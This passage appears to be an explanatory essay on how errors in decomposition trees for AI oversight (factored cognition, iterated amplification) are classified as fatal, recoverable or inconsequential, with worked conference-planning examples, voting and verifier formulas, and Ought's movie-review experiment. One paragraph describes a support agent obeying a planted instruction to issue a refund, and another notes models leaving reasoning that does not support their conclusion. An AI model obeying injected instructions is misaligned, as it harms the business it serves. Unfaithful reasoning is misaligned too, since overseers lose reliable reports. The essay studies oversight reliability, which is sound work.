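# Fatal, recoverable and inconsequential errors in decomposition trees

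## Decomposition trees and the assumption that every step must be right

A decomposition tree splits a hard question into smaller questions, which can be split again, and includes a rule for combining the answers at each split. Each step in the tree is a node. The bottom nodes answer their subquestions directly. A higher node combines the answers from the nodes below it and passes the result, its subanswer, to the node above it, its parent. The top node is the root, and the root answer is the answer to the original question. Long multiplication by hand has this structure, as does a company audit in which one team checks the accounts, another checks the contracts, and a partner who has read neither writes the verdict from their summaries.

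AI researchers became interested in decomposition trees because of a problem with supervision. Developers often train AI systems on human judgements of their output, which stops working once the output is too complicated for a human to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. It proposes iterated amplification, in which a person picks useful subquestions, gives them to copies of an AI model, and combines the answers. The model is then trained to reproduce the combined answer, which makes it a better assistant for the next, harder round. In experiments on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, the model learned almost as fast as one trained on the true answers. But a hand-written program stood in for the person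 and did all the splitting, so the experiments did not test whether people can break up real questions this way.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding from a body of research whether the next AI system is safe to deploy. People could check easier subtasks and use those judgements to assess the main task. This helps as long as each subtask is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues don't claim to know how often that is true of the research they care about.

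The non-profit Ought named the general idea factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment about which questions you could answer in 15 minutes at a computer, first alone, then with the ability to delegate up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of yourself who each have 15 minutes, and then with 100 assistants for every copy too. In a 2018 talk, Ought described a version for real people. Each participant sees one question in an isolated workspace and can take notes, reply, or pose subquestions, which go to other participants. Nobody needs to understand the whole problem. This is attractive for oversight because the reasoning is visible, in steps small enough for a person to endorse one at a time, so a bad result could come only from a sequence of endorsed steps. Ought called this far from a guarantee. In the talk, Ought also worried that if the steps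 were automated, even a low rate of misplaced confidence could cascade as algorithms made many choices in a row.

### The all-or-nothing model

There is a very simple way to put a number on that worry. Let ε, the per-node error rate, be the chance that a node makes an error of its own when its inputs are correct, and let N be the number of nodes. Go through the tree from the bottom up. The first node is right with probability 1−ε. Given that it is right, the second is right with probability 1−ε, so both are right with probability (1−ε)². Carry on to the root and the chance that every node is right comes to

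P(every node right) = (1−ε)^N.

The all-or-nothing model treats this as the chance that the root answer is right.

The chance that every step is right falls quickly as the tree grows. Splitting a question in two, and then splitting each part again until there are six levels of splits, gives 64 questions at the bottom and 63 combining nodes above them, or 127 nodes in all. If each node is right 99% of the time, the whole tree has a 28% chance of being right under this model. At 95% per node the chance is about 0.15%, and at 99.9% it is 88%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula to calculate how many steps a task can have before the chance of success drops to a chosen level s. The answer is ln(s)/ln(1−ε), where ε is the error rate per step. With a 1% error rate, the chance of success drops to 50% after 69 steps. They are fairly optimistic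 about this result, since cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task about ten times longer.

To get from single nodes to the root answer, the model needs four assumptions:

- every node has the same error rate;
- errors are independent, so a slip at one node makes a slip elsewhere no more or less likely;
- nobody repairs an error after a node has made it;
- every node is necessary, so one wrong node anywhere makes the root answer wrong.

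The best-known use of the formula is in an argument about language models rather than about splitting questions. Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that if each token has probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1−e)^n. He concluded that such models are "doomed" and that only a major redesign would fix them. His slide didn't state the assumption that errors in different tokens are independent. LeCun mentioned it in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, calling it "a very strong assumption", and by September 2025 he had added it to the slide (LeCun 2025).

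The formula fits tokens poorly because a question usually has many acceptable wordings and one odd word seldom makes an answer wrong. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that only some 5% to 10% of tokens matter much, and gives those tokens their own error rate. If each of a hundred tokens has a 99% chance of being right, all of them are right 37% of the time. If only ten of the hundred can go wrong in a way that matters, the figure is 90%. Arbuzov and colleagues base their case on other people's findings and concede that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their formula on a single benchmark, so it is better as an objection to LeCun than as a forecast. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, reasonably concludes that the algebra is fine and that researchers need to test whether errors in working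 systems really are independent and unrecoverable.

The same assumption appears in work on decomposition itself. The research group EleutherAI had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, evaluate nested arithmetic expressions one step at a time. With one level of nesting, the model got 66% right, against 15% when it had to answer in one go. But accuracy fell to 39% with two levels and 17% with three. On a harder task, where each function called several copies of the one below it, accuracy fell from 22% to 5.7% to 0.9%. These scores are now out of date. EleutherAI wrote that a major problem with factored cognition is that "every step must be performed correctly for the ...". This is a fair description of nested arithmetic, where a wrong intermediate number nearly always ends up in the result, but EleutherAI was making a much broader claim about factored cognition in general.

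Some tasks do require every step to be right. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) chose the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take just over a million moves, and a single wrong move fails the test. A system that errs on 1% of moves should expect to fail after about a hundred. Meyerson and colleagues completed every move correctly by having several model calls vote on each one. They acknowledged that large real-world tasks might survive a handful of errors, but said they wanted a case where no error is tolerable. That's a reasonable choice for a stress test, but because the puzzle satisfies the necessity assumption by construction, it can't show whether an ordinary question does.

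### A conference for 60 people

An ordinary question, then: "Can a 60-person conference be held in this town on 14 June for under €50,000?" The answer is yes if the conference hall is free that day, at least one of three hotels has rooms for the group, and four costs add up to less than the limit. The tree has 11 nodes, shown here with the true answer at each:

- Root: do the hall, the rooms and the cost all work out? Yes.
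  - Hall: is it free on 14 June? Yes.
  - Rooms: does at least one hotel have rooms? Yes.
    - Hotel A: yes.
    - Hotel B: yes.
    - Hotel C: no.
  - Cost: do the four items add up to less than €50,000? Yes, they come to €40,000.
    - Hall hire: €8,000.
    - Hotel rooms: €18,000.
    - Food: €12,000.
    - Transport: €2,000.

Eight of the nodes involve looking something up. The root, the rooms node and the cost node only combine their inputs, but errors can occur there too, for instance in addition. Suppose a different person or model handles each node and each is right 95% of the time. The all-or-nothing model then gives a 0.95^11, or 57%, chance of a correct final answer. That seems low for a question that a competent assistant could settle with a few phone calls.

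Unequal error rates can't be the explanation. If the average error rate stays at 5%, the chance that all eleven nodes are right is at most 57%, however much the rates differ between nodes. In the worst case, one node fails 55% of the time and the other ten never fail, which lowers the chance to 45%.

An average error rate that rises as the work goes on could do more damage, and the evidence on this is mixed. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in this setting fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Models made more mistakes in later turns when the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier ones. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. A tree with isolated workspaces should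 avoid most of it anyway, because each node receives only its own question and the subanswers from below, with no long record of earlier mistakes to imitate.

On longer tasks, it is unclear whether AI agents fail at a constant rate. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that they do, per minute of the time a human would need for the task. This amounts to the all-or-nothing model with minutes in place of nodes. Ord abandoned that view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found that failure rates fell as tasks went on for every model examined. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that the data behind both positions can't settle the question, because tasks differ in difficulty and agents fail the hard ones early. The tasks that last longer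 are mostly easy ones, so the pooled failure rate falls even if the rate within each task never changes. Running the same task several times can help separate these explanations. When Zhao did this with public data, the results for five leading models were evidence against a falling rate, but only under assumptions that the data can't test. In a newer release of the data, the result depended on how the human times had been obtained.

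Dependence between errors could change the 57% figure more. If each node still errs 5% of the time but the errors always occur together, all eleven nodes are right in 95% of runs. If no two errors ever occur in the same run, the figure is 45%. Trees that use one AI model at every node probably have some clustering, because the copies share their weights and training data. Bowkis and colleagues expect such shared causes to correlate the uncertainties in AI-written research. They see this as a problem, since ten findings that share a hidden flaw look like ten separate pieces of support. But clustering also raises the chance of an error-free run. That isn't a good reason to design a tree to have clustered errors, but it is another reason not to take the 57% literally.

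A run in which all eleven nodes are right gives the right root answer whether or not the assumptions about repair and necessity hold. If some nodes are not necessary, some of the remaining 43% of runs also give the right answer, so 57% is a lower bound. The same is true if errors can be repaired, provided that the repairs don't make correct subanswers wrong.

If errors are independent and each node has a 5% chance of one, exactly one node errs in 33% of runs and two or more err in another 10%. So about three quarters of the runs that the all-or-nothing model counts as failures contain only one error, such as misreading hotel C's calendar, writing down €3,000 for transport, or checking the hall for the wrong day. How far the true success rate lies above the floor therefore depends largely on which of the 11 possible errors, made alone, would change the answer from yes to no.

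## Three kinds of error, defined by their effect on the final answer

To find out whether an error mattered, work out what the root answer would have been without it. Courts do something similar with the "but-for" test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Philosophers have built theories of causation on the same idea, the best known being David Lewis's from 1973, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*. For a decomposition tree, the test has four steps:

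1. Take one run of the tree, with all its answers, and pick a node that made an error.
2. Put the right answer in place of the wrong one.
3. Keep every other node's own work as it was, mistakes included, and recompute the answers from there up to the root.
4. Compare the new root answer with the old one.

A node's own work here means what it does with its inputs, so its answer can change when an input changes. For example, if the person adding up the conference costs left out transport the first time, they leave it out again when the food figure changes, but use the new food figure in the total.

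Repaired errors need a different comparison. The root answer is already right, so taking the error away changes nothing. Take away the repair instead, and see whether the root answer becomes wrong. This gives three kinds of error:

- A **fatal error** makes the root answer wrong, and without it the root answer would have been right.
- A **recoverable error** would have made the root answer wrong if no check or later step had detected and repaired it.
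- An **inconsequential error** leaves the root answer unchanged although nobody repairs it.

All three can occur in the conference tree, where the true answer is yes. Suppose the hotel A node wrongly returns "full". Hotel B still has rooms, so the rooms node still returns yes. This is called masking, when a step's output stays the same despite a wrong input, and it makes the error inconsequential. Now suppose the food node returns €25,000 instead of €12,000. The total rises to €53,000, so the cost node returns no, and so does the root. Correcting the food figure to €12,000 changes the root answer to yes, so the error is fatal. If the transport node returns €4,000 instead of €2,000, the error is inconsequential because the total, though wrong at €42,000, is still under the limit.

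The mistaken €25,000 for food would be a recoverable error if the person adding up the costs thought €417 a head was odd, rang the caterer and corrected the figure. Without the correction, the answer would have been no. An error in the transport figure would still be inconsequential if the same person corrected it, because the answer would have been yes anyway.

The food node makes the same mistake in the fatal case and the recoverable one. An error counts as recoverable only if it was actually repaired, so an error that a check could have caught but didn't is fatal. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for tracing failures in groups of AI agents, uses a different rule. If an agent invents a fact and a verifier meant to catch such errors misses it, the failure is attributed to the verifier, because the group could still have recovered until then. Under the test used here, both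 mistakes are fatal, because correcting either one would have made the final answer right.

Recoverable and inconsequential errors are easy to confuse in an experiment because both end in a right answer. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) planted wrong numbers in the written reasoning of language models solving maths problems. They checked by hand that each number would spoil the final answer if the model carried it through, so a right answer had to mean that the model had recovered. Sometimes a model corrected the mistake explicitly, but the same model could also return to the right number without mentioning the error, leaving written reasoning that didn't support its conclusion.

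A degrading error makes the root answer less precise, complete or well supported, but still acceptable. Such an error may not change the answer to a yes-or-no question. If the organisers had asked what the conference would cost, the transport error would have given them €42,000 instead of €40,000, which is 5% too high but good enough for most planning. Identifying a degrading error requires comparing the quality of the root answers with and without the error, and somebody must decide in advance what counts as acceptable.

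### A node's own errors and inherited ones

When the error in the food figure is fatal, the food, cost and root nodes all give wrong answers, but only the food node introduces a mistake. The cost node correctly adds the figures and compares the total with the limit, and the root correctly combines its inputs. Yet changing the cost node's "no" to "yes" would fix the root answer just as well as correcting the food figure, so applying the test to every wrong answer would count one mistake several times.

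The test should therefore apply only to a node's own errors, meaning answers that differ from what a flawless node would have given with the same inputs. The "right answer" in step 2 is the right answer for those inputs. Suppose the cost node receives an incorrect €25,000 for food and also makes an addition error, giving a total of €58,000. Correcting the node's own error changes the total to €53,000. The food error remains and needs a separate test.

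Developers face the same problem when deciding what to fix. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that reads a message containing a planted instruction to issue a full refund, decides to comply, and then calls the refund function. The call moves the money, but it only carries out the decision made one step earlier. Blocking it would prevent the refund but wouldn't improve the decision.

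A borderline case occurs at the bottom of the tree when hotel A's website is out of date, so that even a careful reader gets the wrong answer. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) judges each step on the evidence available at the time, so by that standard the reader made no error. That seems fair to the reader, but when assessing the reliability of the root answer, it makes more sense to count this as the hotel node's own error, since no lower node produced it and the tree still has to handle it.

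### The same mistake in different runs

Each class applies to a particular error in a particular run, not to a node in the tree. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about causes in general, that a cause is always a variable taking a specific value, never the variable itself. If everything else is right, any food figure below €22,000 keeps the total under the limit, so an erroneous figure of €15,000 is harmless but one of €25,000 is fatal. If transport is also wrong at €4,000, the threshold for food drops to €20,000. A food figure of €21,000 is then fatal, although it would have been harmless without the transport error.

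In the hotel example, wrongly marking either A or B as full is harmless on its own. If both errors occur in one run, no hotel seems to have rooms, because C really is full, and the root answer is wrong. Correcting either error would fix the answer, so both are now fatal. This is the right result, but it means that there can be more fatal errors than failures. Shah points out that when a failure needs two errors, testing each separately makes both look fully responsible, and their effects add up to about twice the real one. His remedy is the Shapley value, which averages each step's contribution over all combinations of the other steps and here gives each error half the responsibility. This is useful for dividing blame, but correcting one error would still have been enough.

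If a third mistake in that run makes the hotel C node wrongly answer "free", the rooms node answers yes again, which is correct but for a false reason. C's error fits none of the three definitions, because it makes the root answer right without anyone detecting or repairing a mistake. Such cancelling errors are best treated separately, not counted as recoveries. An organiser who relies on the "yes" and rings hotel C will find no rooms there, and a reviewer who corrects only C's error will make the root answer wrong. *Debugging the Undebuggable Why Multi Fault Programs Break Debugging and Repair Tools* (2025) describes similar problems in programs, where one bug hides the effects of another or several bugs combine to cause a new failure.

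Whether an error is fatal also depends on the correct root answer. Suppose the hall isn't free on 14 June, so the correct root answer is no. Putting food at €25,000 is now harmless, because the root answer would be no anyway. The dangerous mistake is to check the wrong day and answer that the hall is free. A rate of fatal errors measured only on questions whose correct answer is yes may therefore not hold for questions whose correct answer is no.

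### When two errors are each enough

In the original conference example, the hall is free and the correct root answer is yes. If the hall node wrongly answers "taken" and the food node wrongly answers €25,000, either error alone is enough to make the root answer no. Correcting only the hall error leaves the cost too high, and correcting only the food error leaves the hall unavailable, so neither error passes the test for a fatal error. Yet calling both inconsequential would be absurd, since the root answer is wrong and these are the only errors in the tree.

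Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, analyzes the same problem using a forest fire, where lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. If the forest burns only when both happen, each is a but-for cause of the fire, like the two hotel errors. If either is enough, as with the hall and the food, preventing only one does not stop the fire. In that case, Halpern treats the pair as the cause and calls each event "part of a cause".

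The same solution works for trees. A set of errors is fatal if correcting all of them makes the root answer right and correcting only some of them does not. An ordinary fatal error is a set of one. In a failed run, an error is inconsequential only if it belongs to no fatal set. So if hotel A is also wrongly "full" in this run, the hall and the food form a fatal pair and the hotel error is inconsequential. Woydt and colleagues define but-for causes in this way, as combinations that pass the test while no smaller part of them does. (Minimal cut sets, which engineers use, run in the other direction and list errors that are just enough to cause a failure. The hall error and the food error are one cut set each.)

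The but-for test is enough for trees, but Halpern goes further. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Billy's would have shattered the bottle anyway, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, but most people would still say that she broke it. Halpern gets this result by removing Suzy's throw while holding some facts fixed, such as Billy's rock not hitting. The equivalent in a tree would be a root node that reads "taken" for the hall and stops before reading the cost. One could reasonably say that the hall error produced the wrong answer. But an organiser who corrects only the hall will then read the cost and get "no" again, which is what matters for reliability.

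Researchers who study failures of AI agents often want to attribute each failure to a single error, and their rules for choosing it differ mainly in what they assume happens after it is corrected. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a decisive error as one whose correction turns failure into success, assuming that later steps are also corrected. If several errors qualify, the earliest is chosen. In the example of the hall and the food, this rule picks whichever node worked first. That may be reasonable when agents take turns, but two people can look up the hall and the food at the same time, and then the order doesn't matter. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition in which the agents carry on from the corrected step as they normally would, and may make new mistakes. A decisive step exists only if some single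 correction restores success, so a failure may have no decisive step. In practice, Xia, Gao and colleagues don't rerun anything; they use a language model to judge from the log which step best fits the definition.

Other work does not try to blame every failure on a single error. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, argue that naming a single cause misrepresents outcomes with several sufficient causes, and they assign two such causes a responsibility of one half each. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, call blaming a single step "often ill-posed" because they found failures that any one of several corrections could repair, as with the two hotels.

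This matters more in larger trees. With eleven nodes and a 5% error rate, only about one run in ten contains two or more errors, so testing errors one at a time is usually enough. With 127 nodes and the same rate, the average run contains more than six errors.

### Local, propagated and restored errors

An earlier classification sorts errors by where they arise. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, had language models write out their steps on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list, and compared every step with the correct one. A step is fully correct if it and everything that feeds into it have the right values and come from the right computations. Otherwise it can have one of three errors:

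- a local error, if its inputs are right but its own computation is wrong;
- a propagation error, if its computation is right but at least one input is wrong;
- a restoration error, if its value is right although its computation is wrong.

This separates a node's own errors from inherited ones. The models, which are now old, usually made more propagation errors than local errors, so they could often do single steps but went wrong when building on earlier results.

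The conference tree shows some gaps in the categories. When hotel A is wrongly marked "full", the rooms node has a wrong input and computes correctly, so it has a "propagation error" even though its answer is right and nothing propagates. The root above it has right inputs and a right computation, but it isn't fully correct because something further down was wrong, and none of the three errors fits it. A cost node that receives a wrong food figure, adds incorrectly and gets a wrong total doesn't fit any category either.

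A bigger omission is that these categories ignore an error's effect on the final answer. Food at €25,000 and transport at €4,000 are both local errors, though only the food error is fatal. The cost node's phone call to the caterer counts as a restoration error, but so would an addition mistake that happened to cancel the food error. Dziri and colleagues found at least one error in the working behind 82.3% of the correct answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplications. They suspected that the models had seen many such problems with their answers in training and were partly recalling the answers. If so, the errors were harmless because the answer never depended on the working, whereas hotel A's error is harmless because hotel B has rooms. Labelling the steps can't distinguish these explanations, but changing a step and checking whether the final answer changes can at least show whether the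 answer depends on that step.

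## How combining rules pass on or absorb wrong subanswers

The chance that a wrong subanswer makes its parent's answer wrong, called the transmission probability, t, depends largely on how the parent combines its inputs. In the conference tree, t is zero for a mistake about hotel A, because the rooms node masks it, and one for a mistake about the hall. For now, suppose that the parent's other inputs are right and that the parent applies its rule correctly.

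### Rules that count yeses

Many combining rules have the form "answer yes if at least k of the n inputs are yes". Setting k = n gives "all must hold", which is the root's rule. Setting k = 1 gives "any suffices", which is the rule for the hotels. An input can change the output only if exactly k−1 of the other inputs are yes, since only then does it decide whether the count reaches k. If each of the others is yes with probability p, independently, then

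t = C(n−1, k−1) · p^(k−1) · (1−p)^(n−k),

where C(n−1, k−1) is the number of ways to choose k−1 inputs out of n−1. For "all must hold" this comes to p^(n−1), the chance that every other input is yes. For "any suffices" it is (1−p)^(n−1), the chance that every other input is no. With three inputs, the values are:

| Rule | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must hold | 81% | 25% | 1% |
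| At least two of three | 18% | 50% | 18% |
| Any one suffices | 1% | 25% | 81% |

No rule in the table absorbs errors well in every column. Checking three hotels protects against a mistake about one of them if hotels in the town usually have rooms. If they are usually full, a single wrong "free" is likely to be the only yes, which makes the final answer wrong. Correlation between the true answers also affects how often a mistake changes the final answer. Suppose each hotel is full on 10% of nights, but always on the same nights because of a trade fair. Then a mistake about one hotel changes the final answer 10% of the time, rather than the 1% expected if the hotels filled up independently.

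### Majority votes on one question

The table treats the inputs as answers to different questions. When several people or models answer the same question, the right answers are all the same, so one wrong vote out of three changes nothing. A wrong result takes at least two errors. If each of three voters is wrong with probability ε, independently, then exactly two are wrong with probability 3ε²(1−ε), because there are three possible pairs and the remaining voter must be right. All three are wrong with probability ε³. Adding these gives

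P(majority of three wrong) = 3ε² − 2ε³.

With three voters, an error rate of 10% becomes 2.8%, and 1% becomes 0.03%. With five voters, 10% becomes 0.86%. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) gives the formula for any number of voters, which comes from the Condorcet jury theorem. The theorem also shows that when each voter is wrong more often than right, the majority is wrong even more often than a single voter. With three voters, an error rate of 60% becomes 65%.

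A majority vote also depends on a correct count. If the node that counts the votes reports the wrong winner 10% of the time, the overall error rate is 12.2%, which is worse than asking a single voter. Software can count votes almost perfectly, so counting errors are easy to avoid when the answers are a plain yes or no. They are harder to avoid when a model has to decide whether two long answers agree.

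Lack of independence is a much bigger problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from or contradicts the other. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Kohli calculates the effective number of votes as n/(1+(n−1)φ), where n is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. For this panel φ was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above 2.6.

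That ceiling describes how much the share of wrong votes varies, which doesn't fully determine how often the majority is wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that if shared causes make voters less reliable on some questions but never worse than chance, a majority vote still converges on the truth as voters are added. Some error remains only if a typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right on some questions. Such questions seem to exist for current models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions.

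### Sums, best options and free judgement

When a node compares a sum with a limit, an error matters only if it uses up the margin, which is €10,000 for the conference. Suppose errors in the hotel bill follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of €5,000. The chance that one reaches €10,000 is 2.3%. If the true cost were €47,500, the same kind of error would change the answer 31% of the time. So t depends on the margin, which nobody knows exactly before the work is done, though a total close to the limit is a good reason to check the figures again. (Someone who uses the total itself has a different problem, since every error affects it.)

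Independent errors in a sum partly cancel. Four such errors with a standard deviation of €2,500 each have a combined standard deviation of €5,000, which again gives a 2.3% chance of crossing the limit. If one cause, such as a wrong headcount, moved all four figures together, the combined standard deviation would be €10,000 and the chance 16%.

When a rule picks the best of several options, whether an error changes the result also depends on a margin. An organiser who wants the cheapest caterer will still choose correctly if a mistake in one price is smaller than the gap between the two lowest prices. But each extra option adds another chance that an error will make a worse option look best. If ten worse options each have an independent 5% chance of looking better than the best one, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will.

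This matters for AI systems that generate many candidate steps and keep the highest-scoring ones. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, cite earlier work in which widening such a search made reasoning worse because the search favoured steps with inflated scores. In their own tests with a small maths model, a search that kept the partial solutions with the best step scores averaged 46.0% over five benchmarks. Generating whole solutions first and using the same scores to weight a vote between them averaged 59.4%. Inflated scores were only part of the cause. In one example, the search kept computing further terms of a sequence, and each step was correct and scored almost perfectly, but none brought the proof any closer.

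Often a person or model combines the subanswers by judgement rather than by a fixed rule. No formula then gives t, which can differ from one judge to the next. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied models that check maths solutions step by step. In one case, a model repeated a wrong intermediate result and accepted it. When the researchers altered the model's internal state just before the relevant paragraph of the same solution, the model worked out the arithmetic, found the mistake and rejected the step. Making a model stricter helped it catch errors but also made it reject more correct solutions, and a single transmission probability would not capture both effects.

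### The two directions of error

That difference is easiest to see when a node checks an argument and accepts it only if every step holds. Suppose an argument has n steps and a separate judge assesses each one. Let α be the false-rejection rate, the chance that a judge rejects a sound step, and β the false-acceptance rate, the chance that a judge accepts a flawed one. If the judges err independently, a sound argument passes with probability

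(1−α)^n.

An argument with k flawed steps passes only if the judges miss all k flaws and also accept the remaining n−k steps, which has probability

β^k · (1−α)^(n−k).

If judges have a 5% error rate in both directions on each step, a sound 20-step argument passes 36% of the time, and one with a single flawed step passes 1.9% of the time. The all-or-nothing model puts the chance of a right verdict at 0.95^20, or 36%, in both cases. This is correct for the sound argument but far too low for the flawed one, whose verdict is right 98% of the time. The flawed argument gets the right verdict by luck about 3% of the time, when one judge misses the flaw and another wrongly rejects a sound step.

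The sound argument is 19 times as likely to pass as the flawed one. For a single flaw, this ratio is (1−α)/β, which doesn't depend on n. If half of all arguments are sound and the rest have one flaw, 95% of those that pass are sound, whether they have 2 steps or 100. But fewer arguments pass as length increases, and at 100 steps only 0.6% of sound ones would. So under these assumptions, "all must hold" is less useful for long arguments, but the ones it accepts are no less trustworthy. The proportion of arguments that are sound matters more for trust. If only one in twenty is sound, half of those that pass are flawed.

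Unlike a rule that requires every judge to accept, "any suffices" accepts when a single judge does, so false acceptances get through easily and false rejections rarely matter. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) applies both rules, and a majority rule, to three checks of the same piece of model reasoning. If each check independently accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, requiring all three to accept cuts false acceptances to 0.1% but raises false rejections to 27%. Accepting when any one check does swaps these two rates, and requiring a majority makes both 2.8%.

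*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* found the same pattern in practice when it used a model to identify which speakers at city council meetings were members of the public. Requiring two classifiers to agree gave the highest precision (the share of positive answers that are right), at 0.930. Accepting a positive answer from either of two classifiers gave the highest recall (the share of true cases found), at 0.854. A majority vote of three gave the best balance between precision and recall.

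Whether a false rejection or a false acceptance does more harm depends on how the checker's verdict is used. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) considers a solver that explores partial solutions to a puzzle and abandons those that a checker judges hopeless. A false rejection can permanently discard the path to the solution. If that path has M checks and each wrongly rejects it with probability α, it survives them all with probability (1−α)^M. A false acceptance only wastes time if the solver searches exhaustively, because the solver will eventually find that the path leads nowhere. For someone deciding whether an AI system is safe to deploy, a false acceptance is usually the greater concern, since approving an unsound safety argument is worse than asking for another one.

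A threshold between "all" and "any" can reflect these costs. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking code and verifying facts. They estimated each model's two error rates on half of the items and used them to choose the threshold k for the other half. This reduced the expected cost of mistakes by about 16% compared with a simple majority. Most of the gain came from choosing k to suit the costs while treating errors as independent, and less than a fifth came from modelling the correlations. Adding votes from the same model hardly helped, because repeated samples nearly always failed on the same items.

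### Ought's experiment with movie reviews

Ought tested the "all must hold" rule with human judges in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). The experiment was small and is now mostly of historical interest, but few others have had people judge separate steps of an argument without seeing the whole.

An expert read a movie review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that the expert could call true or false with at least 90% confidence, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then supported the claim, true or not, with subclaims, and supported each subclaim with quotes from the review. Another expert added quotes as rebuttals. Judges saw one step at a time. Some estimated how likely a subclaim was, given the quotes, and others estimated how likely the main claim was, assuming the subclaims were true. Ought accepted a claim only if every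 step in its tree seemed valid, which it called a weakest-link rule.

The analysis covers 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. The full trees, which Ought called depth 2, had 4.2 steps on average, and at least four people judged each step. To turn their estimates into one verdict, Ought chose a percentile of the estimates and a threshold that this percentile had to exceed. The best settings for depth 2 gave these results:

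| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 10 | 14 |
| False claims | 1 | 24 |

Trees with subclaims reached a precision of 0.91, a recall of 0.42 and an accuracy of 0.69. Trees in which quotes supported the main claim directly reached an accuracy of 0.65, and Ought didn't think the data showed a real difference between the two kinds. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance.

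As the formulas predict, this rule gave high precision and low recall. If false rejections were independent, a recall of 0.42 over 4.2 steps would mean that about 19% of steps in trees for true claims failed. But the figures are fragile because only eleven claims passed, and one more false acceptance would have lowered the precision to 0.83. Ought also chose the percentile and the threshold after seeing the data, looking for the highest recall with a precision above 0.8. It settled on the 1st percentile and 23%, so in practice a step failed if even one judge thought it very unlikely. This applied the weakest-link rule a second time, to the judges within each step.

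Other settings did much worse. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, precision fell to 0.60, recall rose to 0.50 and accuracy was 0.59. With the median and a threshold of 75%, recall was 0.25 and accuracy 0.55, barely better than the 0.51 from rejecting everything. The underlying problem was that judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also usually gave even false claims more than a 50% chance of being true.

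Ought studied the mistakes at the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold, where there were 9 false positives and 12 false negatives. Judges overlooking a missing piece of key evidence contributed to 8 of the 9 false positives, and so did individual steps that were still too complex. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a movie's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the movie's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading, but the reviewer was excited about the movie's artistic treatment of history. The flaw was in the step from the subclaims to the claim, and no one could point it out in a rebuttal because rebuttals had to be quotes.

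In another tree, quotes calling some activists "kids" and "brats" seemed to support the claim that they were in high school. The review as a whole made it clear that they were immature adults, but no short quote did. More careful judges wouldn't necessarily have fixed this error, because it came from splitting up the evidence.

Of the 12 false negatives, 6 involved evidence that was too indirect or ambiguous to fit into a small tree, such as two paragraphs of description that together imply praise. In 5, it wasn't clear that the main claim was true. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and trees contributed substantially to 8. The low recall therefore partly reflects bad arguments for true claims, which a good judge should reject, and the 19% per-step figure overstates how often the judges were at fault.

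The experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment and chose claims suited to small trees, and some judges saw several steps of the same tree. The results are reasonable evidence that separate judges can find weak steps in false arguments, but they are little evidence of how well the method would work on harder questions.

### Later tests with models

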